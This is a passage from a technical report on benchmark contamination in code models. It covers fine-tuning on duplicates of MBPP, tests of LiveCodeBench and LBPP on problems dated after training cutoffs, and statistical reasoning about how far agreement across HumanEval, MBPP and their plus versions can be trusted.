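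Tracking benchmark scores during training can miss contamination, so the training data still needs to be filtered. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, entered the model's training data by mistake. The developers were tracking benchmark scores and would have investigated a sudden jump, but the inflation was slow and looked like ordinary progress.

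### Fine-tuning on half of MBPP

To measure how much duplicates in training data raise a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 on versions of half the MBPP tasks. They tested it on both halves, about 210 tasks each, and used HumanEval as a control.

The training data contained exact copies of the tasks in one condition and semantic duplicates written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the other. For each task, Claude wrote five rewordings and five alternative Python solutions. Each solution had to pass MBPP's tests, differ in structure from the earlier ones and include a comment above every line of code. For both conditions, Claude also wrote the step-by-step reasoning that the model learned to imitate. Training went through the data ten times.

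A third condition used examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data that were similar in meaning to MBPP problems but not duplicates of them. The table shows percentages with standard errors, which appear in another version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026).

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, half used for training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 ± 3.44 | 55.3 ± 3.88 |
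| Exact copies | 63.0 ± 3.32 | 48.8 ± 3.45 | 49.2 ± 3.90 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 ± 3.42 | 53.6 ± 3.44 | 67.0 ± 3.67 |
| Similar examples, not duplicates | – | 48.8 ± 3.45 | 53.1 ± 3.90 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP test problems raised the score on those problems by 16.6 points. The score on the other MBPP problems rose by 2.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. The HumanEval score fell by 6.1 points, or ten problems, which could also be chance. This is a very narrow form of benchmark-specific overfitting, since there is no sign that the gain carried over to HumanEval or even to the rest of MBPP.

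Semantic duplicates produced a smaller gain of 8.7 points on the tasks used for training, but also raised scores by 7.2 points on the other half and 11.7 points on HumanEval. If the two HumanEval scores were independent, that last gain would be 2.2 standard errors (p about 0.03). The two trained models differ by 17.8 points on HumanEval, or 3.3 standard errors. These calculations leave out chance variation between training runs, and Spiesberger and colleagues report only one result for each condition.

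The gain on the half of MBPP left out of training is less certain, because the original model already scored 6 points higher on that half than on the other, according to Spiesberger and colleagues. If the 46.4% in the table is the average for both halves, the original model scored about 49.4% on the tasks left out and 43.4% on the others. Semantic duplicates would then have added only about 4 points on the tasks left out and about 12 on those used for training. Exact copies would have produced no gain on the tasks left out.

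Averaged over both halves, training on exact copies raised MBPP scores by 9.5 points and training on semantic duplicates raised them by 8.0, so the two would look almost the same without the control. HumanEval scores fell with exact copies but rose with semantic duplicates.

The third condition suggests that similarity alone isn't enough to raise a score. But its examples came from data that Olmo 3 had already trained on, so training on them again may have had little effect. The model may also have already encountered the ideas behind the "unseen" half of MBPP, because the search found duplicates of all MBPP problems in its original training data.

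### Why HumanEval improved

The rise on HumanEval surprised Spiesberger and colleagues. They suggest that their semantic duplicates were rich enough to require some generalisation, so the model learned basic programming that also applies to HumanEval. A model can learn more from five solutions to a task, with every line explained, than from a single solution. The scores also support their explanation, because HumanEval improved more than either half of MBPP, whereas knowledge of particular MBPP tasks should help most on MBPP. Exact copies covered the same tasks and didn't help on HumanEval.

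The benchmarks themselves may overlap, so that a training problem that duplicates an MBPP task can also duplicate a HumanEval problem. For example, MBPP's `similar_elements` task is to find the elements that two lists share, and HumanEval's problem 58 is to return the same elements, sorted and without repeats. Both benchmarks also concentrate on the same few programming concepts. In *PythonSaga* (2024), annotators assigned each problem to a concept, and five basic concepts covered 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of MBPP.

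Overlap would have to be extensive to explain the whole gain. The original model failed about 73 HumanEval problems, and the model trained on semantic duplicates solved about 19 more in total, so roughly a quarter of the failed problems would need a counterpart in one half of MBPP. The exact copies contained the same counterparts, but that doesn't rule out overlap, because a model may recognise an idea in a HumanEval docstring more easily after training on five wordings and five solutions than after memorising one of each.

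The format of the model's answers could also account for part of the rise. A copy of Ai2's model card, titled *Text Generation*, lists the same model at 77.2% on HumanEval+ and 60.2% on MBPP+ before this fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues measured only 55.3% on HumanEval, which should give a higher score than HumanEval+ because its tests are weaker. Even after fine-tuning, their score of 67.0% was ten points below Ai2's HumanEval+ figure. If their set-up rejected correct programs, fine-tuning could have recovered some of them by changing how the model presents its answers. However, exact copies should also have taught the model to present its answers properly.

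### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could run a first test on the programs from the original experiment, without any new training. They would mark every HumanEval problem that has a counterpart among the MBPP tasks used for training, then compare the gains on marked and unmarked problems. If they marked 40 problems and overlap caused the whole gain of 19, the model's success rate would have risen by about 48 percentage points on those 40 and stayed the same on the other 124. If the model had become better at basic programming, both groups should have improved, by about 12 points each if the gain was even.

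Retraining would give stronger evidence, because marked problems may differ from the rest in difficulty. It would require three models trained on different sets of semantic duplicates:

| Training set | HumanEval gain if overlap explains it | HumanEval gain if programming improved |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of all the tasks used before | Large | Large |
| The same set without tasks that have a HumanEval counterpart | Little or none | Slightly smaller |
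| The same set without an equal number of randomly chosen tasks | Somewhat smaller | Slightly smaller |

The third model is necessary because removing tasks also reduces the amount of training data. If the second and third models did equally well on HumanEval, overlap would not be the explanation. Each model should be trained with several random seeds and also tested in Ai2's own prompt format. If the original model scored close to 77% in that format and fine-tuning added nothing, the 11.7 points probably came from the prompt format.

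*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes a precedent for the second model, in a similar test of phi-1, a small code model. Training on a set of synthetic exercises had greatly raised phi-1's HumanEval score, and a standard search for copied text found no contamination. Its developers then removed more than 40% of the exercises, including some that only vaguely resembled HumanEval problems, and retrained the model. It still outperformed StarCoder. Similar exercises were therefore not the only reason for phi-1's lead, but comparing phi-1 with a different model doesn't show how much they contributed.

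### Choosing a control benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues paired each benchmark they trained on with a control. In the MBPP experiment, the HumanEval control showed that the gain from exact copies was narrow. The experiment also shows that a control should test the same skill with different problems. Searching two benchmarks for semantic duplicates before training would show whether one is a suitable control for the other. The search needs to include problems that share an algorithm, because a search for shared wording would miss the pair that asks for the common elements of two lists.

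In the paper's experiments on logic puzzles, training on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of MuSR's murder mysteries raised accuracy from 66.0% to between 85% and 88% on both halves. Accuracy on the control benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed within two points of its original 28.3%. On ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the copied half and 43.4% on the other. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy little or lowered it, and accuracy on the control benchmark, ARC Challenge, hardly changed.

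One objection to this line of research is that developers may not need models to generalise far beyond their training data, because they could try to include every common task in training. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but argue that developers who pursue it should say openly that they have abandoned the usual separation of training and test data. They also say it is unclear whether filling the gaps between familiar examples, even perfectly, would be as useful in practice as solving unfamiliar problems.

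The objection is strongest for tasks like MBPP's, because someone who needs a nested list flattened gets the same working program whether or not the model has seen the task before. But if a model passes MBPP because its training covered those tasks, the score measures how well the training covered common exercises, and a programmer with an uncommon task can't infer much from it.

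## Results on problems written after training

A model can't have memorised a problem first published after its training ended. HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, so newer models could have seen their problems in training. To rule out leaked copies as the explanation for a high score, researchers can write new problems or collect published ones whose dates show they are newer than the model's training data.

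Even a problem written after a model was trained may resemble one in its training data. A contest problem from last week may be a semantic duplicate of an exercise from ten years ago, because the same algorithms recur. To tell which problems are new, researchers also need to know the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Developers usually give only the month, and some give no date at all.

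### How LiveCodeBench collects and dates problems

Programming competition sites hold regular contests with new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses scripts to collect these problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and label each with its contest date. To test a model on unseen problems, it uses only contests held after the model's training cutoff, or after the model's release date if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

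The June 2024 version has 511 problems from roughly the previous 12 months, with 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues chose mostly beginners' contests because models at the time scored close to zero on harder ones. They left out problems with images and problems that accept several correct answers. The sites' own ratings divide the 511 problems into 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard.

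Each problem has 17 tests on average. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, but LeetCode doesn't, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote small programs that generate test inputs for the LeetCode problems. The final version of the paper, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), extends the collection to 612 problems, the latest from August 2024.

### HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench in 2024

Jain and colleagues tested 52 models and compared their HumanEval+ scores with their scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. They used only the 125 easy problems published since September 2023, because the DeepSeek models seemed to have trained on earlier ones. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

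Closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, and base models had similar scores on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The models that did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on LiveCodeBench were mostly fine-tuned versions of open models.

The smallest instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench. It beat Command R+, a model about a hundred times larger, on HumanEval+ but scored much lower than Command R+ on LiveCodeBench. The 6.7-billion-parameter version and another open model, CodeQwen, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on the contest problems. The standard errors are about 4 points, so chance can't explain gaps this wide.

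Jain and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting to HumanEval, and suggest that the fine-tuning data for open models lacked variety. EvoEval's Subtle problems also suggest overfitting, since they lowered the scores of two instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder models more than those of their base versions. But fine-tuning also raised scores on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, so at least some of what the models learned carried over to new problems. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder rose from 16.3% to 23.6%, and Llama 3 (70 billion) and Phind-CodeLlama gained 8.2 and 9.5 points.

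### LBPP, a newly written set

Matton and colleagues had people write new problems instead of collecting them from contests. Their benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. The annotators all had competitive programming experience. They could take ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online, but they couldn't copy an exercise from a website or a language model. Each problem also had to be one that a strong internal model couldn't solve. Matton and colleagues disqualified about a third of the proposed problems for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

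Across 28 models, scores on LBPP correlated strongly with scores on both older benchmarks. The rank correlation between HumanEval and LBPP, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.95, and models moved an average of only two places between the two rankings. The table shows the six models that moved four or more places.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% (1st) | 74% (5th) | 50% (5th) |
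| Codestral | 82% (5th) | 48% (20th) | 40% (9th) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% (8th) | 64% (joint 11th) | 34% (14th) |
| Qwen1.5 (110 billion parameters) | 73% (12th) | 57% (joint 15th) | 30% (16th) |
| Qwen2 (72 billion) | 74% (11th) | 67% (joint 7th) | 42% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) | 73% (14th) | 66% (joint 9th) | 39% (10th) |

Claude 3 Haiku fell the most places in the ranking from HumanEval to LBPP, but this could be due to chance. The six models that overtook it scored 2 to 6 points below it on HumanEval and 1 to 8 points above it on LBPP. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead on LBPP has to be about 7 points to be significant.

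Mistral Large is a clearer case. On HumanEval it led GPT-4o by 2 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4, but on LBPP it trailed them by 13 and 14, more than three standard errors. Its fifth place on MBPP was an early sign of this. MBPP isn't always a better guide than HumanEval, though, since Codestral ranked eleven places lower on MBPP than on LBPP.

DeepSeek-Coder moved up four places, although smaller models from the same series were among LiveCodeBench's clearest cases of possible overfitting. Model size may explain the difference, or the two new benchmarks may test different things.

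### Difficulty as a rival explanation

LiveCodeBench and LBPP are harder than HumanEval as well as newer. A small model may have learned to write simple functions well without learning the algorithms that contests require. Its high HumanEval+ score and low LiveCodeBench score would then both be accurate, and the difference in difficulty could explain the gap without leaked problems or overfitting.

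AtCoder and Codeforces problems also differ in form, since they require a whole program that reads its input as text and prints the answer, not just a function. A model fine-tuned only on single functions could solve the underlying problem and still handle the input wrongly.

Comparing models with each other removes only part of the effect of difficulty. If every model's score dropped by the same amount, harder problems would be enough to explain it. Unequal drops look more like overfitting, but harder problems can cause them too, because two models that both solve easy problems may differ greatly on hard ones. Mistral Large could have matched GPT-4o on HumanEval because both solved nearly every problem there, and fallen behind on LBPP because it was weaker at harder problems.

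LBPP's difficulty also depends on which model the annotators' problems had to make fail. Cohere's own models may share some of that model's weaknesses, which would put them at a disadvantage. Three of the four Cohere models ranked lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, though only by one or two places.

### Before and after the cutoff

Comparing older and newer problems within one benchmark keeps their source and format the same. If a model does much better on LeetCode problems published just before its training cutoff than on those published just after, the older ones may have been in its training data.

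Jain and colleagues found that several models scored lower on newer problems. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the series was released. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from after its training cutoff in late 2023. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

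These models' scores dropped at different times, and other models, including GPT-4-Turbo, showed no large change, so a sudden increase in LeetCode's difficulty is unlikely to explain the drops. AtCoder scores stayed fairly steady, which suggests the leaked material came mainly from LeetCode.

Contests can also become harder gradually, and that would lower scores after any date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, corrected for this by subtracting the change in control models' scores:

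jump = (model's score before − after) − (controls' score before − after).

The control models have training cutoffs later than all the problems, so the tested model's cutoff date does not affect their scores. If their scores also fall at that date, the problems probably got harder. For example, if the tested model falls from 50% to 35% and the controls fall from 80% to 74%, the tested model's drop is 15 − 6 = 9 points larger than the controls'.

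Zhang and Stadie compared results on problems from the 160 days before and the 160 days after each date tested. For GPT-4o, this gave about 207 problems before and 194 after. The jump was 9.0 points at GPT-4o's cutoff (p = 0.023) and 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (p = 0.017). Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates. Rising difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation for these two models' jumps.

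Four models with cutoffs in 2024 showed no clear leakage. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero, with margins of 6 to 8 points. DeepSeek-V3's jump of 5.1 points was not significant at its own cutoff, but it had significant jumps at two earlier dates. GPT-5's result was −11.9 points because the controls improved more than it did on the later problems. The method assumes that the tested model and the controls would change by the same amount without leakage, so it doesn't work for that comparison.

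Altered versions of the same problems provide another way to control for difficulty. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o's score fell from 82.4% on problems from 2020 to 63.8% on problems from 2024. The published gaps imply that its score on the altered versions fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%. If difficulty alone explained the first drop, the second should have been similar.

A model can train on the sources of a benchmark's questions and still show no drop in score on problems written after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the drop after the cutoff largely disappeared. This supports the leakage explanation for the original drop, since rewording should not remove a difference in difficulty.

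The absence of a drop in newer models is therefore hard to interpret. *InteractBench* (2026) found only gradual changes for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on contest problems divided by year. It averaged each year's problems with all later ones, which would make even a sudden drop look more gradual.

Researchers can't make any of these comparisons on HumanEval, because it has no problems newer than 2021. The comparisons help them choose contest problems that a model hasn't seen, but those problems are still harder than HumanEval's.

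### Ten techniques on old and new problems

Kadam compared changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. He tested ten techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure, seven of which require no training. He used HumanEval+ to check whether the code remained correct.

Kadam took 155 new problems from Codeforces contests held after 1 July 2026, using the method that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They collected Codeforces and olympiad problems during live contests, before any solutions appeared online, and excluded LeetCode because they considered its problems easier and especially prone to leakage. They based their difficulty tiers on Codeforces ratings, and in 2025 no model they tested solved any problem in the hardest tier.

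He tested four models with these cutoffs:

- **Claude Opus 5.5:** June 2026
- **Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters:** January 2025
- **Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters:** January 2025
- **gpt-oss-120b:** June 2024

The table shows the two models with the highest HumanEval+ scores. The first row gives the score from one ordinary call to the model, and each of the others gives the change in points from a technique that could use up to four calls. Kadam ran everything three times and averaged the results. He fine-tuned only the Gemma models.

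| Technique | Opus 5.5, HumanEval+ | Opus 5.5, new contests | Gemma 4 31B, HumanEval+ | Gemma 4 31B, new contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 96.40% | 69.82% | 96.06% | 27.68% |
| Instructions to write good code | +2.70 | −1.11 | +1.90 | +0.39 |
| Planning before coding | −4.99 | −0.05 | −10.50 | +2.92 |
| Fixing problems found by code analysers | −6.17 | +2.35 | −9.94 | +0.80 |
| Criticising and revising its own code | −6.90 | −1.89 | −11.08 | −1.52 |
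| Review by a second copy of the model | −0.59 | −3.96 | −3.81 | +1.14 |
| Adding style guides and secure examples | −6.65 | +2.92 | −9.70 | +1.25 |
| Choosing the best of four programs | +1.71 | −1.79 | −2.05 | +1.45 |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | – | – | −8.68 | −0.41 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions | – | – | −10.59 | +0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | −7.72 | +0.43 |
| 95% margin | ±1.41 | ±5.67 | ±3.16 | ±6.26 |

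HumanEval+ scores fell in 14 of the 17 cases. The often-quoted loss of 9.94 points comes from the code analysers, but Gemma lost more, 11.08 points, with self-criticism. On the new contests, no technique changed any of the four models' scores by more than the margin. The margins come from comparisons with the best-of-four method, so they are approximate for changes from a single call.

The weakest model on HumanEval+, gpt-oss-120b at 81.27%, gained from all seven techniques that it could use, by 0.31 to 8.11 points.

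Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+ together, 58 of them scored below a single ordinary call to the model. On the new contests, 57 scored above it, but every gain was within the margin of error.

### Were 155 problems enough?

The contest set was large enough that, with a margin of error of 6.26 points, a real loss of 9.94 points would be statistically significant about 88% of the time. The measured change with code analysers was +0.80 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −5.5 to +7.1 and excludes a loss of that size. It also excludes the losses from the other six techniques that lowered Gemma's HumanEval+ score by more than 7 points.

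The evidence is weaker for Opus 5.5. Self-criticism lowered its HumanEval+ score by 6.90 points, and the interval for its change on the contest problems, −7.6 to +3.8 points, includes a loss that large.

A drop of the same number of points is a larger share of a model's successes when its starting score is lower. On HumanEval+, Gemma fell 9.94 points from 96.06%, losing about one in ten of its successes. It solved only about 43 of the 155 contest problems, so losing one in ten there would mean solving about four fewer, a drop of 2.9 points. The contest set is too small to detect a drop of that size, since reducing the margin of error to 2.9 points would take more than 700 problems.

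A technique can also fix wrong programs, and there are many more of those on the contest set. Let p be the original score, b the share of correct programs that the technique breaks and f the share of wrong programs that it fixes. Then

change in score = f(1 − p) − bp.

If a technique broke 10.5% of Gemma's correct programs and fixed 4% of its wrong ones, Gemma's HumanEval+ score would fall by 9.9 points, because almost none of its programs there are wrong. Its contest score wouldn't change, because fixes would add 2.9 points and breakages would remove 2.9. These hypothetical rates closely reproduce the analysers' result without assuming that any problems leaked.

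Kadam considers both contamination and this kind of ceiling effect, and concludes that the contest results can't distinguish between them. If contamination is the cause, Gemma's first answer may be a memorised solution, which planning or revising could replace with a new and less reliable program.

On two other sets of new problems, the results differ between the two models. On LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025, after Gemma's training cutoff, nine of the ten techniques raised its score by 7.9 to 15.1 points, all more than the margin of 5.8. Gemma started at 69.9%, so its score could have risen or fallen. The techniques therefore don't make Gemma's code less correct in general.

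For Opus 5.5, however, some of the harm also appears on new tasks. DeepSWE, the benchmark of whole software projects, came out about a month after the model's training cutoff. Planning, code analysers, self-criticism and added examples each lowered the model's DeepSWE score by 6.7 to 8.9 points, just beyond the margin of 6.66. The same four techniques hurt it most on HumanEval+, so its losses on that benchmark may reflect real damage.

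Testing Gemma on new functions as easy as HumanEval's would help separate the explanations. If it started near 96% and again lost about ten points, the loss could be explained without memorised HumanEval solutions. If it lost little, contamination would be the better explanation.

### How a dated benchmark ages

A problem is new only to models trained before it was published. Moving the start date forward to test newer models leaves fewer problems and wider margins of error. When Jain and colleagues excluded problems from before September 2023, 349 of the 511 problems in the 2024 version of LiveCodeBench remained.

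LiveCodeBench's sixth release ends in April 2025 and Opus 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, so Kadam left Opus 5.5 out of his LiveCodeBench results. The last public LiveCodeBench Pro set, which ends in September 2025, was also too old, so he collected new contests. *CurveShift* (2026) used results for 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, but the problem was newer than the model in only about 15% of model-problem pairs.

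A LiveCodeBench score, such as those in the reward experiment, is evidence of how a model performs on unseen problems only if the problems come from contests held after the model's training. Two papers can both report LiveCodeBench scores but use problems from different dates and of different difficulty.

LBPP has no supply of new problems to replace the old ones. Matton and colleagues published it because they thought researchers would trust an open benchmark more than a hidden one, though they knew they couldn't control later leakage. Models trained since its release in 2024 may have seen its problems, just as later models saw HumanEval's.

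## What agreement across benchmarks shows

When a training method raises scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+, the evidence that the model has become better at programming is closer to two confirmations than four, because each plus version grades the same programs as its base version. Testing on new problems adds a different kind of evidence, since it can expose leakage that raised all four scores.

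### Convergent validity

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as shyness directly, so they check a test of it against other tests of the same trait. Scores on a shyness questionnaire should agree with teachers' ratings of the same children. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, paired it with discriminant validity, the requirement that tests of different traits agree less. If the shyness questionnaire agrees equally well with an honesty questionnaire, both may mainly measure how people answer questionnaires. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same standard to language models, whose results on a benchmark should correlate "with, and only with" results on tests of similar abilities.

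Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. According to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, the entries for one trait measured by one method show reliability, or how consistent the measurement is. Agreement between different methods is evidence of validity.

These benchmarks are meant to measure skill at writing short Python functions, and their method includes the problems, prompt format and tests. HumanEval and HumanEval+ differ only in their tests, so agreement between them is close to a reliability check. Agreement between HumanEval and MBPP is better evidence of a shared skill because they have different authors, problems and prompt formats. But their methods still overlap, since both run short Python functions on fixed inputs.

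Trait and method can be hard to separate. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of the framework, lists this ambiguity among the problems that have limited its use. In MBPP, for example, a model has to work out a function's name and inputs from the tests, and doing so could count as part of programming or as familiarity with MBPP's prompts.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on benchmarks of various abilities and safety properties. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The rankings on one social bias benchmark were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

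Desai and colleagues didn't study programming, but *TestGenEval* (2024) provides a similar case. Models write tests for existing code in this benchmark, yet their scores correlate better with HumanEval than with TestEval, another test-writing benchmark. One model, Gemma 9B, failed to follow TestEval's prompt.

### Correlations among code benchmarks

Two benchmarks can agree about which model is better even if one is much harder. Michels and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and 69.2%, so Fable 5 scores higher on both. Researchers therefore usually compare rankings rather than raw scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

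The table shows rank correlations calculated from the scores that Matton and colleagues published for 28 models, including scores on LBPP, their set of newly written problems.

| Benchmarks | All 28 models | The 14 best on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| HumanEval and LBPP | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| MBPP and LBPP | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because HumanEval scores range from 17% to 92%, and almost any benchmark would rank the models at those extremes the same way. Among the 14 models that rank highest on HumanEval, HumanEval and MBPP agree much less. Selecting models by HumanEval rank reduces HumanEval's own correlations most, so the second column doesn't show that MBPP is the better guide to new problems.

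Across all 28 models, HumanEval agrees more closely with LBPP than with MBPP. LBPP's problems follow HumanEval's style, so a shared format may contribute.

High correlations are also common outside programming. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that including models from a wide range of dates raises these figures. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that statistical methods meant to extract separate abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. HumanEval and MBPP may therefore agree because large, recent models are better at nearly everything.

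No fixed level of correlation counts as agreement. *Benchmark^2* (2026) uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, and treats an average above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low. But with only 164 problems, even two benchmarks of the same skill would rank similar models differently by chance. *BenchBrowser* (2026) allows for this by using as its baseline how well a smaller part of a benchmark reproduces the ranking from the whole.

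Evaluating a training method also requires knowing how changes in scores correlate across benchmarks. The reward experiment by Ouyang and colleagues provides 20 trained models, each with a score change on all four benchmarks.

| Changes compared | Rank correlation across 20 trained models |
|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 0.86 |
| MBPP and MBPP+ | 0.59 |
| HumanEval and MBPP | 0.24 |
| HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | 0.10 |

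With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the last two could easily be zero. Noise explains some of the weakness, because most of the changes were small and random variation in HumanEval scores is unrelated to random variation in MBPP scores. That would pull the correlation towards zero even if training affected both skills equally. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share their random variation, which pushes their correlation up. The result still shows that the 0.86 correlation between HumanEval and MBPP across different models is a poor guide to whether a gain on one will come with a gain on the other.

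Gains on SWE-bench also don't reliably predict gains on other coding tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* compares seven models trained for SWE-bench with their starting models on other tasks. The trained models did better in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in the other 18.

Benchmarks may rank models differently partly because some models have had more practice than others at a given benchmark's tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

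None of the 24 benchmarks tests code, and HumanEval has no training problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data and that brought rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. A similar experiment on HumanEval and MBPP could show how much of their disagreement comes from practice.

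A new benchmark adds little if researchers could have predicted its result. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predict a model's score on a new code benchmark from its results on existing problems, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. For four CodeLlama models, the predicted pass@1 scores were off by 2.15 points on average. That error is small for an overall score, but many reported gains from training methods are no larger.

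### How much each further score adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a training method raises a model's HumanEval score. Either the model has become better at writing short functions, or it has overfitted to HumanEval. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

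| Further result | If programming improved | If the model overfitted to HumanEval | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP rises | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| HumanEval+ rises, given the rise on HumanEval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |
| MBPP+ rises, given the rise on MBPP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |

The HumanEval+ gain adds little because it is likely under both explanations, as memorised and lucky programs usually pass the added tests too. The same applies to MBPP+ once MBPP has risen. If each plus score depends only on its own base score, the three results together give

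7 × 1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 8.9.

If real improvement had a 50% probability after the HumanEval gain, the MBPP gain would raise it to 87.5%, and adding the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores would raise it only to 89.9%. Treating these three results as independent, and each as informative as the MBPP gain, would wrongly give a combined likelihood ratio of 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 and a probability of 99.7%.

A plus score provides more evidence when it stays flat than when it rises. In the example, HumanEval+ stays flat with probability 0.10 if programming improved and 0.20 if the model overfitted, so a flat score halves the odds of real improvement. The plus scores would also provide stronger evidence if the suspected fault were training on weak tests. If HumanEval+ had only a 0.30 chance of rising under that fault, a rise would triple the odds of real improvement.

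The same issue arises in *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library cataloguing tasks. *SHELF* presents one subject-labelling task in four forms, and most of the rankings agreed with those from real library data. The paper describes the four forms as "not four independent validations".

### Leakage of both problem sets

A third explanation is that both HumanEval and MBPP leaked into the training data. Gains on all four benchmarks are about as likely under this explanation as under real improvement, so they barely help distinguish the two. Adding other old benchmarks wouldn't help if they could have leaked too. One leaked set may even be enough to raise all four scores, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks also raised HumanEval scores.

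To extend the example with more invented figures, suppose that after the HumanEval gain, real improvement and overfitting each have a probability of 45%, and leakage of both problem sets has a probability of 10%. The other three scores are as likely to rise under leakage as under real improvement. A score on new problems has a 60% chance of rising under real improvement, but only 10% under overfitting or leakage.

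| Explanation | After the HumanEval gain | After gains on all four | If new problems also improve | If new problems stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming improved | 45.0% | 74.9% | 94.7% | 57.0% |
| Overfitting to HumanEval | 45.0% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| Leakage of both problem sets | 10.0% | 16.6% | 3.5% | 28.5% |

Gains on all four benchmarks are evidence against overfitting to HumanEval alone, which makes leakage more likely than before. A gain on new problems then makes leakage unlikely.

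A flat score on new problems is harder to interpret. In the example, real improvement is still the most likely explanation, because the new set may be too small or too hard to show the gain. Kadam's 155 contest problems, for instance, were too few to detect a 10% drop in the number of problems Gemma solved. The new problems may also require a different skill. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that models fail more often on LiveCodeBench problems that need more complex code, but finds no such trend on HumanEval or MBPP.

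### What each pattern suggests

In the table, "up" means a gain too large to plausibly be chance, and "flat" means the measurement is precise enough to rule out a similar gain. A change that merely fails to reach significance doesn't count as flat. At the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder model's scores, for example, the changes on HumanEval and MBPP must differ by about 6.3 points for the difference between them to be significant, so a gain of five points on HumanEval and none on MBPP would not be enough to show that the benchmarks disagree.

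| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Base scores up, plus scores flat | More false passes, perhaps from training on weak tests | Read the programs that fail the added tests, then retrain with stronger tests |
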